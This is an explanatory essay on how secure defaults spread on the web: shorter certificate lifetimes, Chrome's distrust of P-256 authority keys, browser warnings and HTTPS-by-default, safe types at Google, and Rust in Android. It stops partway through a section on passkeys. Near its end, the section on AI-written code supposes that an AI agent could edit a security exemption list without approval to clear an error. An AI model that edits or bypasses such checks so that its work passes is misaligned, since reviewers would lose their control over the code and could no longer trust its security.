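Let's Encrypt will reduce the default lifetime of its certificates for the first time on 10 February 2027, to 64 days, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). It will reduce the lifetime again, to 45 days, on 16 February 2028. Other certificate authorities have to shorten theirs too, because industry rules cap all certificates at 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

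Let's Encrypt advises renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which leaves time to fix a failed renewal. The table below shows the work this involves, assuming each manual renewal takes an hour.

| Certificate lifetime | Renewed every | Renewals a year | Hours a year by hand, one certificate | Hours a year by hand, 20 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 365 days (near expiry) | 1 | 1 | 20 |
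| 90 days | 60 days | 6.1 | 6 | 122 |
| 64 days | 42 days | 8.7 | 9 | 174 |
| 45 days | 30 days | 12.2 | 12 | 243 |

A first installation took roughly an hour, and practice would shorten that. Even at 15 minutes each, the 243 renewals a year in the last row would take a business with 20 certificates about 61 hours. Software would run 243 times a year instead of 20, with no extra human time unless something breaks.

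Shorter certificate lifetimes may well break some sites. Helme suspects that many sites renew on a fixed schedule, typically every 60 days. A 64-day certificate would still leave them four days to spare, but a 45-day certificate would expire 15 days before each renewal, and visitors would see a warning until the site renewed it.

The remedy is ACME Renewal Information, or ARI, which lets the authority tell the client when to renew. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) traces the idea to January 2022, when Let's Encrypt had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in its own checks. A client that supports ARI can replace a certificate before the authority revokes it.

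Owners who don't know their certificates renew on a fixed schedule are also the least likely to notice when renewal fails. Let's Encrypt used to email people whose certificates were about to expire, but in 2025 it stopped and deleted the addresses to protect subscribers' privacy and save money. It now recommends separate monitoring, which owners have to set up.

Even with good monitoring, shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to fix problems. Ristić (2026) calculates in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that a 47-day certificate renewed at 30 days leaves about two weeks for a fix. The seven-day certificates that browser makers plan for newer cryptography would leave three days, or about one if the failure happened on a weekend.

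Proving control of the domain is often the hardest part to automate. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) describes a new challenge in which the owner adds a DNS record once and leaves it there. The client then doesn't need permission to change the site's DNS records to renew the certificate, so a hacked client can do less damage.

### A forced change in December 2026

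On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography. US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting cryptography in use, but named no algorithm. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. P-256 is a standard elliptic curve that many key pairs use. Visitors to affected sites will then see a full-page warning.

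For now, the rule applies to the authorities' keys but not to the website's own. A browser checks a chain of signatures. A root key it already trusts signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's key signs the website's certificate. If the root key or the intermediate key uses P-256, Chrome will reject the whole chain.

In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted 340 authority certificates with such keys. About 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on them, and nearly all of those website certificates will expire before the deadline. Most owners will therefore get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal without noticing the change.

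Short lifetimes make this possible. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on 3 March, 12 days before the deadline. If websites still used three-year certificates, with issue dates spread evenly, only about 9% would expire in time. Google (2015) gave more than a year's notice when it retired an older algorithm, SHA-1, compared with about 15 weeks this time. In December 2015, it set a final date of January 2017 at the latest.

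But the authorities have to act first, because renewing under an old P-256 key achieves nothing. A 90-day certificate issued under such a key from mid-December onward will still be valid on 15 March, when Chrome will reject it. Software that renews after 60 days will replace a December certificate in February. Someone who renews by hand just before expiry won't replace it that early, and may first hear of the problem from a customer.

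Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, has the most to move, about 15 of the 23 percentage points. All nine of its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256. Hurst, who founded the authority, explains that the smaller keys made web pages load slightly faster, and that experts expected a quantum computer to break both sizes at about the same time.

Let's Encrypt avoids most of this work because its elliptic-curve roots and intermediates already use larger, 384-bit keys. In *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026), Let's Encrypt asks the makers of ACME clients to request 384-bit keys for websites by default too. Changing the default in a popular client can reach many website owners who have never heard of P-256. Portnoy and Warren (2026) report in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that the team behind Certbot was preparing its software to protect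 nearly 50 million domains.

Let's Encrypt also aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates in early February 2027. Quantum-resistant signatures are large enough to slow connections, so the new format, Merkle Tree Certificates, uses one signature for a batch of certificates.

The deadline is still ahead, so nobody can count the sites that will break. Organisations that never automated are the most exposed, and Branscombe (2026), in *CIOs listen up*, doubts that most of them have budgeted for automation. Branscombe estimates that switching certificate authorities might take a year by hand, compared with an afternoon with automation.

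Other systems that use P-256 cannot switch to larger keys nearly as fast as the web can. US phone companies sign caller ID to show that a number is genuine, and Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found that 16 of the 19 root certificates behind those signatures use P-256 and expire in 2035 or later. Larger keys will not help with caller ID until every carrier's equipment can handle a second algorithm. On the web, browsers and servers already accept the larger keys, and software replaces most certificates every few weeks.

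### Certificates for phishing sites

Probably the most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that criminals use it. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2018, many with Let's Encrypt certificates. A certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain, so someone who registers a misspelling of a bank's name can get one as easily as the bank can. Critics want certificate authorities to refuse or revoke certificates for such sites.

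Aas and colleagues reply that an authority is badly placed to do this. It checks a domain when it issues a certificate, but the site's content can change an hour later. Its only sanction is to deny a certificate to the whole domain, which would make little sense if a major news site had one malicious advertisement on one page. Let's Encrypt once checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but later stopped.

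The reply is convincing about who should police fake sites, since a browser sees the page itself and can block only that page. It is less convincing about visitors who had learned to treat the padlock beside a web address as a sign of an honest business. When certificates cost money, a fake site was somewhat less likely to have one, and free certificates removed that weak clue. Charging every honest site $178 for a certificate would be an expensive way to bring the clue back, and phishers could pay too. Browser makers could instead stop presenting HTTPS as a mark of approval, which would be easier once most sites had it.

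## Browsers: from a padlock to asking before an insecure connection

### The padlock

From the 1990s, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of an HTTPS page but no warning beside that of an HTTP page. To stay safe, people had to notice that the small padlock was missing before they typed a password, and know what that meant. A site that stayed on HTTP lost nothing, because its pages looked normal.

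Few people understood the padlock icon. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% thought the padlock meant just a secure connection. Another 59% thought it also meant other protection, and 30% expected only other kinds of protection, such as a defence against phishing. The researchers worked for Google, which already planned to remove the icon, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ published a separate survey in which even fewer people, 7% of 463, gave the correct meaning.

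In a mock online shop with a padlock, 74% of respondents said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without the padlock. People may be less careful in practice. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password, even when the padlock and HTTPS prefix were hidden.

In 2023 Google announced that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that Google thought it harmful for users to mistake the padlock for a sign that a site was trustworthy, because most phishing sites also used HTTPS.

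### Whether people heed warnings

Browsers also had a much stronger signal, a full-page warning, which they used for phishing sites, sites known to spread malware, and HTTPS sites whose certificate failed a check. Laboratory studies had suggested that people clicked past most such warnings. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this in 2013 on 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared their usage data. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed to reach the page.

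| Warning | Firefox click-through | Chrome click-through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six rows, therefore, most people heeded the warning. The malware and phishing warnings came from a list that was almost never wrong, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that a server was misconfigured. That probably explains much of the difference between the rows.

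The gap between the browsers on certificate errors has several causes. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site with a certificate error and clicked through to a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also refused to let anyone past a certificate error on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures were weighted towards less important ones. Akhawe and Felt estimate that these refusals could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

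Extra clicks explain little. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people got past Chrome's.

Chrome users bypassed 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common certificate error, and 57% of those about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, though an expired certificate may also surprise people because the site used to work.

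Two years later Google tried to write a warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced technical terms such as "security certificate" with short, plain sentences. They asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, about the same as guessing. The text from four existing browser warnings did worse, at 36 to 39%.

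The team also changed the appearance of the warning. The button for returning to safety became bright blue, and the link for continuing moved behind the word "Advanced". In a field experiment, they gave users of pre-release Chrome different combinations of text and design:

| Text | Design | People who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
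| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text added 1.2 percentage points and the new design another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of certificate warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

A prompt can thus change what people do without improving their understanding. It works like a default, because the blue button shows which choice the browser maker recommends and many people accept that recommendation. This is useful when the recommendation is usually right, but Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. If half were false alarms and people heeded both kinds equally, 310 of every 1,000 warnings sent somebody away from a safe site.

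A prompt is worth showing when the user has information that the software lacks, such as that the faulty certificate belongs to a colleague's test server. Otherwise the software could allow or block the connection itself. But people rarely stopped to think about these prompts. Nearly half of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning in 2013 did so within 1.5 seconds, and users opened the explanation for only 1.6% of warnings. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to estimate how often a new warning would appear before adding it.

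### The "Not Secure" label

Before 2017, browsers showed a full-page warning for a site with an expired certificate but none for a site with no encryption. Palmer (2014), in *Proposal*, asked browser makers, developers and users to comment on a plan to mark all HTTP pages as insecure. HTTPS's share was about 32% at the time, according to a timeline by the web-services company Cloudflare.

*Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, suggested changing browser security labels in steps as the share of secure use grew. For example, browsers might mark HTTP as dubious once HTTPS passed 65% of use, mark it as non-secure at 75%, and stop marking HTTPS at 85%.

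Google started earlier than that, with a narrower label. Schechter (2016) announced the first step in *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, when just over half of Chrome's desktop page loads used HTTPS. She said Google would move gradually because people do not see a missing icon as a warning and stop noticing warnings that appear too often. From January 2017, Chrome showed "Not secure" in the address bar only on HTTP pages that asked for a password or card number. In October 2017, it extended the label to any HTTP page where someone typed, and to all HTTP pages in Incognito mode, Chrome's private browsing.

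Schechter (2017), in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security*, reports that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms fell by 23% in about three months after the first step. This is a before-and-after comparison, and HTTPS was growing anyway, so the label probably caused only part of the fall.

In July 2018 Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to every HTTP page. By then HTTPS carried 76% of Chrome's traffic on Android and 85% on ChromeOS, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. Google intended the label to motivate site owners to adopt HTTPS as well as to inform visitors, who now had to notice two words instead of a missing padlock. Sites still using HTTP continued to work, but their customers could see the label beside the site's name.

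Two months later Chrome dropped the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages. In *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, Schechter (2018) wrote that people should be able to expect a safe web and see a warning only when something is wrong. She added that HTTP had previously been too common to put a strong red warning on every HTTP page. From October 2018 the "Not secure" label turned red when someone typed into an HTTP page.

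### From an optional setting to a default

But the label appears only after the browser has connected, and by then an attacker on the network may already have read the request or altered the page. Chrome also had no time to show the label when an HTTP address immediately redirected the visitor to an HTTPS one. The visitor saw only the secure page, even though an attacker could have intercepted the first request and sent them somewhere else.

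In 2022 Google added the setting "Always Use Secure Connections", which makes Chrome try HTTPS first and ask before falling back to HTTP. People had to know about the setting and turn it on, so when a site stayed on HTTP, Chrome asked only the visitors who had turned it on.

Google turned the setting on in April 2026 for users of Enhanced Safe Browsing, a stricter mode with over a billion users, and in October for everyone else. Google says Chrome is the first browser to do this by default for all users (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

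Suppose someone follows an old link to a local choir's website. Chrome tries HTTPS first. If that fails but HTTP might work, Chrome shows buttons to go back or continue. The page does not load until the visitor chooses, so they no longer have to notice an indicator such as the padlock. If they continue, Chrome saves the decision for 15 days and restarts that period at each visit, so a regular visitor may have to choose only once.

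On the other hand, every new visitor to the choir's site now sees a warning first. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning* explains that the same can happen on a site whose owner thinks it has already switched to HTTPS. If the site's short address forwards visitors over HTTP to a secure page, Chrome will show a warning before that step, and several such steps can produce several warnings.

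Users can turn the setting off, and Chrome keeps the choice of anyone who had already turned it on or off. Companies can exempt particular sites or prevent employees from turning the setting off.

### How Chrome decided that the time had come

Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced the change a year in advance in *HTTPS by default*. HTTPS had risen from around 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then largely stalled. They concluded that the remaining risk would persist indefinitely if Google did nothing. Even a small percentage of insecure page loads mattered, because an attacker needs only one.

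Google could not have asked this question in 2015 because it would have interrupted people too often. With HTTPS at 30–45%, someone who opened 100 pages a day would have seen 55 to 70 warnings a day if Chrome had warned about every HTTP page. At one page in 50, the rate Thompson and colleagues use for recent browsing, that person would see two a day. Chrome reduces this further by remembering users' decisions and exempting private addresses.

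A private address works only inside a local network, such as one in a home or office. One example is 192.168.0.1, which often leads to a router's settings page. Millions of routers can share that address, so a certificate authority has no single owner to check, and getting a certificate that browsers trust is complicated. HTTP is also less dangerous there, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network. These addresses were the largest source of remaining HTTP traffic. Excluding them raised HTTPS's share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

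Google then tested the default on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Early figures from the full release are lower. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced the release in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, and Pogorelec quotes their finding that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures measure how often the prompt interrupts people, but not how many people click "continue" or how many attacks the prompt prevents.

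During its trials, Google contacted some of the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of them, switching to HTTPS was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Others had a technical reason for staying on HTTP. A manufacturer's setup page might have to use it because browsers block secure pages from sending insecure requests to a device in the home. Chrome added a permission that lets secure pages send these requests with the user's consent, so those manufacturers could switch before the warnings began.

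### Cheap path first, warnings later

This history suggests that a protection spreads best when its designers first make the secure path cheap, and interrupt people about the insecure path only once they would rarely need to. Other cases can test this hypothesis. Site owners can respond to a warning only if they can afford a fix, and free certificates gave them one. Users are more likely to take a warning seriously if they seldom see it.

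The browser case fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because it is one sequence of events with no comparison group. Site owners also faced other pressures. Cloudflare's timeline includes Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance and Google's decision in August 2014 to favour HTTPS sites in its search results, either of which may have persuaded owners who would have ignored a browser label.

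Events also did not fully follow the order the hypothesis suggests. Google put the label on every HTTP page while roughly a quarter of Android traffic was still insecure, and the label probably helped make HTTP rarer. But people could ignore it without clicking anything. A more accurate version of the hypothesis is that a warning should interrupt people less when the insecure case is common and more when it is rare.

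If the hypothesis is right, people will learn to approve permission prompts without reading them when a product shows the prompts often and developers don't yet have an easy way to avoid triggering them. Windows Vista's permission prompts are one test. Evidence that people keep answering frequent prompts carefully would count against the hypothesis, as would a case where warnings alone made developers adopt an expensive remedy.

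### Who sets the rules

A few browser makers decide what people see when they open a site, so they can in effect set rules for every website. Site owners, such as a choir, have no vote. In the 2014 thread *Re: Proposal*, one participant hoped that any warning would be "very subtle" because otherwise "a lot of traffic will be driven away from websites". Google also ranks sites in its search engine. Its plan to reject certificate authorities' P-256 keys gives those affected only about 15 weeks.

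Defenders of the browser makers can reply that an HTTP site puts its visitors at risk even if it only publishes concert dates, because anyone on the network can alter the page on its way to the reader. Chromium's proposal cites reports that Comcast's Wi-Fi service inserted its own advertisements this way. Visitors cannot fix this themselves, and the site's owner has little reason to fix it.

Google also discussed the plan in public almost 12 years before the permission request reached everyone. In that discussion Chew, who worked at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, wrote that HTTPS also needed to become cheap and easy to deploy, which it did. HTTP sites still work for anyone who clicks "continue". Safari, Firefox and Edge try HTTPS first but have so far left the warning optional.

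This reply is a better defence of the rule about HTTP than of Google's power to make such rules. Google asked for comments but made the decision itself, and site owners cannot choose which browser their visitors use. The rule is fair to owners mainly because complying is now free and often automatic. The exemption for private addresses, whose owners have no easy way to comply, was also Google's decision.

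## Frameworks and languages that rule out whole classes of bug

A browser can check that a connection is encrypted, but the site may still contain security bugs. For decades, the usual way to prevent these bugs was to train programmers to be careful. Some programming languages and frameworks (ready-made code for the common parts of an application) now make certain bugs almost impossible to write by accident.

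### Escaping user text by default

A photo-sharing site might tell people about a new album by inserting the album's title into a line of HTML, the markup language of web pages:

`<p>Ana shared an album: TITLE</p>`

If Ana names the album `<i>Lisbon</i>`, her friends' browsers treat the tags as part of the page and show the word in italics. The italics are harmless, but a script in the title would also run, and it could do anything on the site that the friend can do. This bug is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The remedy is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as `<`, with codes, such as `&lt;`. The browser then displays Ana's title exactly as she typed it.

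Escaping one title is easy, but a large application may insert text in hundreds of places. Kern (2014), in *Securing the Tangled Web*, explains that the right treatment depends on where the text goes. A link, for example, needs a different check because an address beginning with `javascript:` runs code when someone follows it. To confirm that a page is safe, a reviewer has to trace each piece of text back to its origin, often through several servers and a database. Kern, a security engineer at Google, writes that his earlier advice relied on training and review. At Google these reduced XSS but never gave much confidence that it was gone.

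Many sites build their pages from templates, which have gaps for the text that varies. A template system with auto-escaping escapes whatever goes into a gap, so a programmer who forgets about XSS is still protected. Better systems escape the text differently depending on whether the gap is in ordinary text, a link or a script. According to Kern, most systems in 2014 escaped everything as if it were ordinary text.

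Programmers sometimes need to insert real HTML, so most of these systems have an override. React, a widely used library for building web pages, escapes text by default and requires programmers to use a property named `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` to insert raw HTML. The long name helps mainly because a reviewer can search for it and find every exception in seconds.

An override that is easy to find can still be wrong. Kern describes a profile page where the programmer turned off escaping for the "about me" field so that people could use fonts and colours. The text came from an editor that produced only harmless HTML, but the server did not check it, so an attacker could bypass the editor and send a script. Kern suggests that such a bug could arise because the programmers writing the browser code and those writing the server code each thought the other group was responsible for the check.

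### How Google removed the unsafe functions

Google responded by stopping programmers from using the override on their own authority. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes the method, which had by then been in use across the company for more than two years.

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and strings (pieces of text). The browser functions that add HTML to a page accept any string, whether or not it has been checked. Google's engineers created a type called SafeHtml for HTML that cannot run an attacker's script, and five similar types for links, scripts and styles. A SafeHtml value is a string in a wrapper, but only a small library of vetted code can make one. The library can make it from text the programmer wrote into the program, which an attacker cannot change, or from a template that always escapes. It can also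 run text through a sanitizer, which strips out anything that might execute. On the profile page, the "about me" text would go through the sanitizer on the server and keep its fonts and colours.

The compiler, which checks and translates code before it runs, then enforces the types. Google extended its compilers to reject every direct use of the dangerous browser functions, including harmless ones, so programmers have to call replacements that accept only the safe types. The check is fast enough for Google's more than two billion lines of code because the compiler does not trace where text came from. The error message includes a suggested fix where possible.

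Programmers whose code cannot work within these rules can ask for an exemption. A security expert reviews the code and, if satisfied, adds the file to a central list. During five months in 2018 and 2019, tens of thousands of engineers together made fewer than eight requests a week on average. After an initial campaign, they asked about one question a week on the company's internal forum, while submitting roughly 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript, the main language of web pages.

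Applying the ban to all code at once would have stopped existing products from compiling, so Wang and colleagues automatically exempted old violations and enforced the rules on new code. They rewrote some of the old code with automated tools and left some until its owners replaced it anyway. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files still had an exemption.

Google built the safe functions and tried them on volunteer projects before making the checks mandatory in early 2018, when programmers already had an easy way to comply. This sequence fits the hypothesis drawn from the history of browser warnings. Unlike a browser warning, a compiler error goes to the person who can fix the problem, and that person can't click past it.

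*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) describes the same method for SQL injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. Google's internal database functions accept commands only as a type called TrustedSqlString, and no function lets programmers add an arbitrary string to one. They have to pass the user's text separately, as a value that the database never treats as a command. Some designs for AI agents use the same separation against prompt injection.

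### What the before-and-after counts are worth

Google's engineers have published counts of XSS bugs for three applications:

| Application | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Large application that moved to strict templates in early 2013 | 31 in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Second large application, with the move unfinished | 21 in 2012 | 9 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Product that adopted the compiler checks early | 10 in the year before | 2 in the year of the change, 1 in the year after |

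The first two rows come from Kern's 2014 article and the third from Wang and colleagues, who counted only DOM-based XSS, the kind that arises in code running in the browser. Kern called his counts anecdotal because application size and programmer training also affect the number of bugs. The numbers are small, and the people who reported them also designed the method. A team may also adopt a new method just after an unusually bad year, when the count would probably have fallen anyway.

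The company-wide evidence is stronger. Wang and colleagues found that DOM-based XSS made up a falling share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Google. A growing share of those XSS reports concerned old, exempted code, even though there was less and less of it. If outside researchers had lost interest in XSS, reports about old and new code should have fallen together. Better training could still explain part of the pattern, because it too would mainly improve new code. But Google had trained its programmers for years without getting close to these results. In the early 2010s, according to Kern, a large application such as Gmail typically had tens of XSS bugs a year. By 2024, the total for all applications built on the hardened frameworks was in the low single digits.

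Other organisations may find this harder to copy. Google keeps most of its code in one repository, requires a review of every change and compiles everything with the same tools, so a small team could change the rules for everybody. A company with twenty separate codebases would have to repeat the work in each one.

Trusted Types, a web standard that grew out of Google's work, moves the check into the browser. On a site that turns it on, the browser's dangerous functions accept only values created by approved code, not ordinary strings. Kotowicz's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* recommends it for writing and reviewing applications as well as protecting them. PortSwigger reports that security engineers found no further DOM-based XSS in the Google applications that adopted it, including Google Contacts. But unless a framework turns it on automatically,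 each site has to choose to use it, so it has the usual adoption problem of optional measures.

### Rust in Android

In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. They may accidentally write past the end of the space set aside for an image, or use memory after another part of the program has freed it. An attacker can often exploit such errors to take over the program. Kern gives the example of a programmer who fixes a memory leak by freeing an object that seems no longer needed, unaware that code elsewhere still uses it. The rule "do not access freed memory" is correct, but following it requires knowing the whole program.

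In Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, the compiler handles this. Each piece of memory has an owner, and the compiler rejects code that might use it after the owner has released it. Rust also checks that a program stays within the memory it has set aside. Java and similar languages prevent these errors too, but they manage memory while the program runs, which slows it somewhat and gives the programmer less control.

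Rewriting all of Android in Rust would take years, so Google wrote new code in Rust and left most of the old code in place. It defends this approach in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The approach works because people keep finding and fixing bugs in old code, so most of the remaining danger is in new code. Suppose a system has 1,000 memory bugs, engineers fix half of the existing bugs each year, and new code adds 500 a year. The total stays at 1,000. If new code adds none, the total falls to 500 after one year and about 63 after four, without anyone rewriting old code.

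Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. In 2019 the share was above 70%, a level that Google treats as typical of the industry. Because the count fell too, growth in other kinds of bug can't be the main reason the share fell. Rust was only part of the cause, since Google also wrote new code in Java and Kotlin and added other defences against memory errors.

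Vander Stoep also estimates the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of code in each language. Engineers had found one in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, before release. That is a rate of 0.2, compared with about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. A rate based on one bug is very uncertain, but the upper limit of a standard 95% interval for a count of one is about 5.6, which would still make Rust's rate roughly 900 times lower. A bigger problem is that people have had many more years to find bugs in the C and C++ code. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that Rust code has far fewer of these vulnerabilities.

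Rust also has an override. The compiler can't check some operations, such as controlling hardware directly, so programmers have to put them in a block marked `unsafe`. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Like React's property name, the marking shows reviewers where to concentrate, and most of Rust's checks still apply inside the block. The one vulnerability was in unsafe code in a program for reading images. It could have let data overflow the space reserved for it, but Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible regions around large pieces of memory, so the program would have crashed before an attacker could exploit the error.

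Security rules often slow programmers down, but Google found the opposite with Rust. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of Android engineers:

- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions before approval.
- Reviewers spent about 25% less time on them.
- Engineers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

Engineers did not choose between the languages at random. They may use Rust more for new, self-contained components, while C++ changes more often involve old code that is difficult to modify, and matching changes by size does not remove that difference. The figures also leave out the time it takes to learn Rust. Still, if Rust were a serious burden once people had learned it, at least one of these measures should show it, and none does. The compiler probably saves time by catching mistakes that reviewers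 or users would otherwise find later.

### When developers have to turn the protection on

Content Security Policy, or CSP, is an older defence against XSS. A site sends the browser a list of the sources it may load scripts from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. If an attacker inserts a script into a page, the policy should stop it from running. But the site's owner has to write the list and keep it up to date as the site changes.

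In 2016 Lukas Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google examined the policies that sites were using. About 95% of the distinct policies that tried to restrict scripts failed to do so, and 99% of the sites with a CSP got no protection from XSS, the attack CSP is best known for stopping. Some owners had allowed scripts written directly into the page, which is what an attacker inserts. Others had approved a large domain that hosted a file that would run any code a visitor supplied. Of the 15 domains that owners most often approved for scripts, 14 had such a weakness. These figures describe what an attacker could bypass, not how often anyone did, and a CSP can serve other purposes.

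Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the list of domains with a nonce, a random value that the server generates for each page and attaches to its own scripts. An attacker can't guess the nonce, so the browser blocks the attacker's script. Google's safe functions pass the nonce along automatically when a program adds a script, which spares programmers a tedious task and makes the defence much easier to use correctly.

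In 2017, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested whether developers use protection that a framework offers but does not apply automatically. They asked 20 computer science students to write the registration system for a social network. A secure system stores only a scrambled version of each password, made with a slow, one-way calculation, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. Half the students used Spring, a framework with a built-in function for scrambling passwords this way, and the other half used a framework that required them to put the protection together themselves. The researchers told half of each group to store the passwords securely.

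None of the ten students without that instruction did so, including those whose framework had the function ready. Calling it would have taken very little code, so difficulty can't be the main reason. They were concentrating on getting registration to work, and it works just as well when passwords are stored as plain text. The participants were twenty students in a laboratory, and some might have taken more care in a job with real customers. The experiment also had no group whose framework scrambled passwords automatically, so it doesn't show how much a default would have helped. Still, it suggests that making a protection available is not enough when leaving it out causes no visible problem.

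### Whether AI-written code inherits the defaults

AI models now write a lot of code, and some of these protections apply to it automatically. A compiler that rejects unsafe HTML does so whether a person or a model wrote the code. Auto-escaping protects a model's code as long as the model uses the template system. An optional function like Spring's helps only if the model calls it, either unprompted or because the user asked.

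*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) is the best-known test that varies the framework. Models write the server side of complete web applications in 14 frameworks and six programming languages, and the benchmark then checks whether each program works and attacks it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program 62% of the time. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Models did worse on both correctness and security in less popular frameworks.

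*AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 40 new applications and newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. It also used GPT-5 to write the attacks, and accepted an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable program and failed against a repaired version of it. The results followed the same general pattern as BaxBench, and the hardest applications were difficult even for the best model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But a program that survives the attacks may still have a flaw that nobody tried to exploit, so both benchmarks overstate how secure the code is.

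These results don't measure how much a framework's defaults help. Models have fewer examples of a less popular framework to learn from, and that framework may also have weaker defaults, so comparing frameworks mixes the two effects. The attacks include injecting database commands, getting the server to return private files, and overloading it. Escaping text in templates prevents none of these, so a model can benefit from that default and still write a program that is easy to attack. A more informative experiment would give the same model the same task in two versions of one framework, one with a protection on by default and the other with it optional.

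Until somebody runs that experiment, it is safest to assume that defaults protect AI-written code only where the code cannot bypass them. Google's exemption list is a good model because a programmer can't add a file to it without a security expert's approval. An AI agent that could edit the list without approval might do so just to get rid of an error message.

### Bugs that remain

All these methods depend on a small amount of trusted code being correct. If Google's sanitizer missed some way of hiding a script, every application that used it would be vulnerable, though one repair would fix them all. Programmers can also bypass the types deliberately. Wang and colleagues show how two lines of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, can make the compiler treat a value as the wrong type. They rely on reviewers to notice such odd-looking code. That protects reasonably well against mistakes,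 but not against a dishonest programmer whose reviewer is inattentive.

Some bugs come from a missing permission check rather than an unsafe function. If the photo-sharing site shows album 1042 to anyone who types that number into the address bar, strangers can see Ana's private pictures. The site escapes the title correctly, its database command is safe and the program makes no memory errors, but it never checks whether the visitor has permission. A compiler cannot determine who Ana wanted to share her album with.

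Frameworks can help with part of this. Kern describes how Google's frameworks handle sign-in, encryption and permission checks for whole families of similar applications, so each team doesn't have to design them again. A framework can also refuse any request that has no explicit access rule, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. But the details of the rule usually depend on the application, so somebody still has to decide that only Ana's friends may open the album, and write that rule correctly.

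## Passkeys: replacing the password at sign-in

To enforce a rule that only Ana's friends may open her album, a site must know who is signing in. Most sites ask for a password, but anyone who has guessed or stolen it can use it.

### Two-step sign-in, first optional and then automatic

Two-step sign-in adds a second check after the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Fortune (2021) reports that Google had for several years been encouraging people to enrol. But in 2018 a Google engineer, Grzegorz Milka, told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it.

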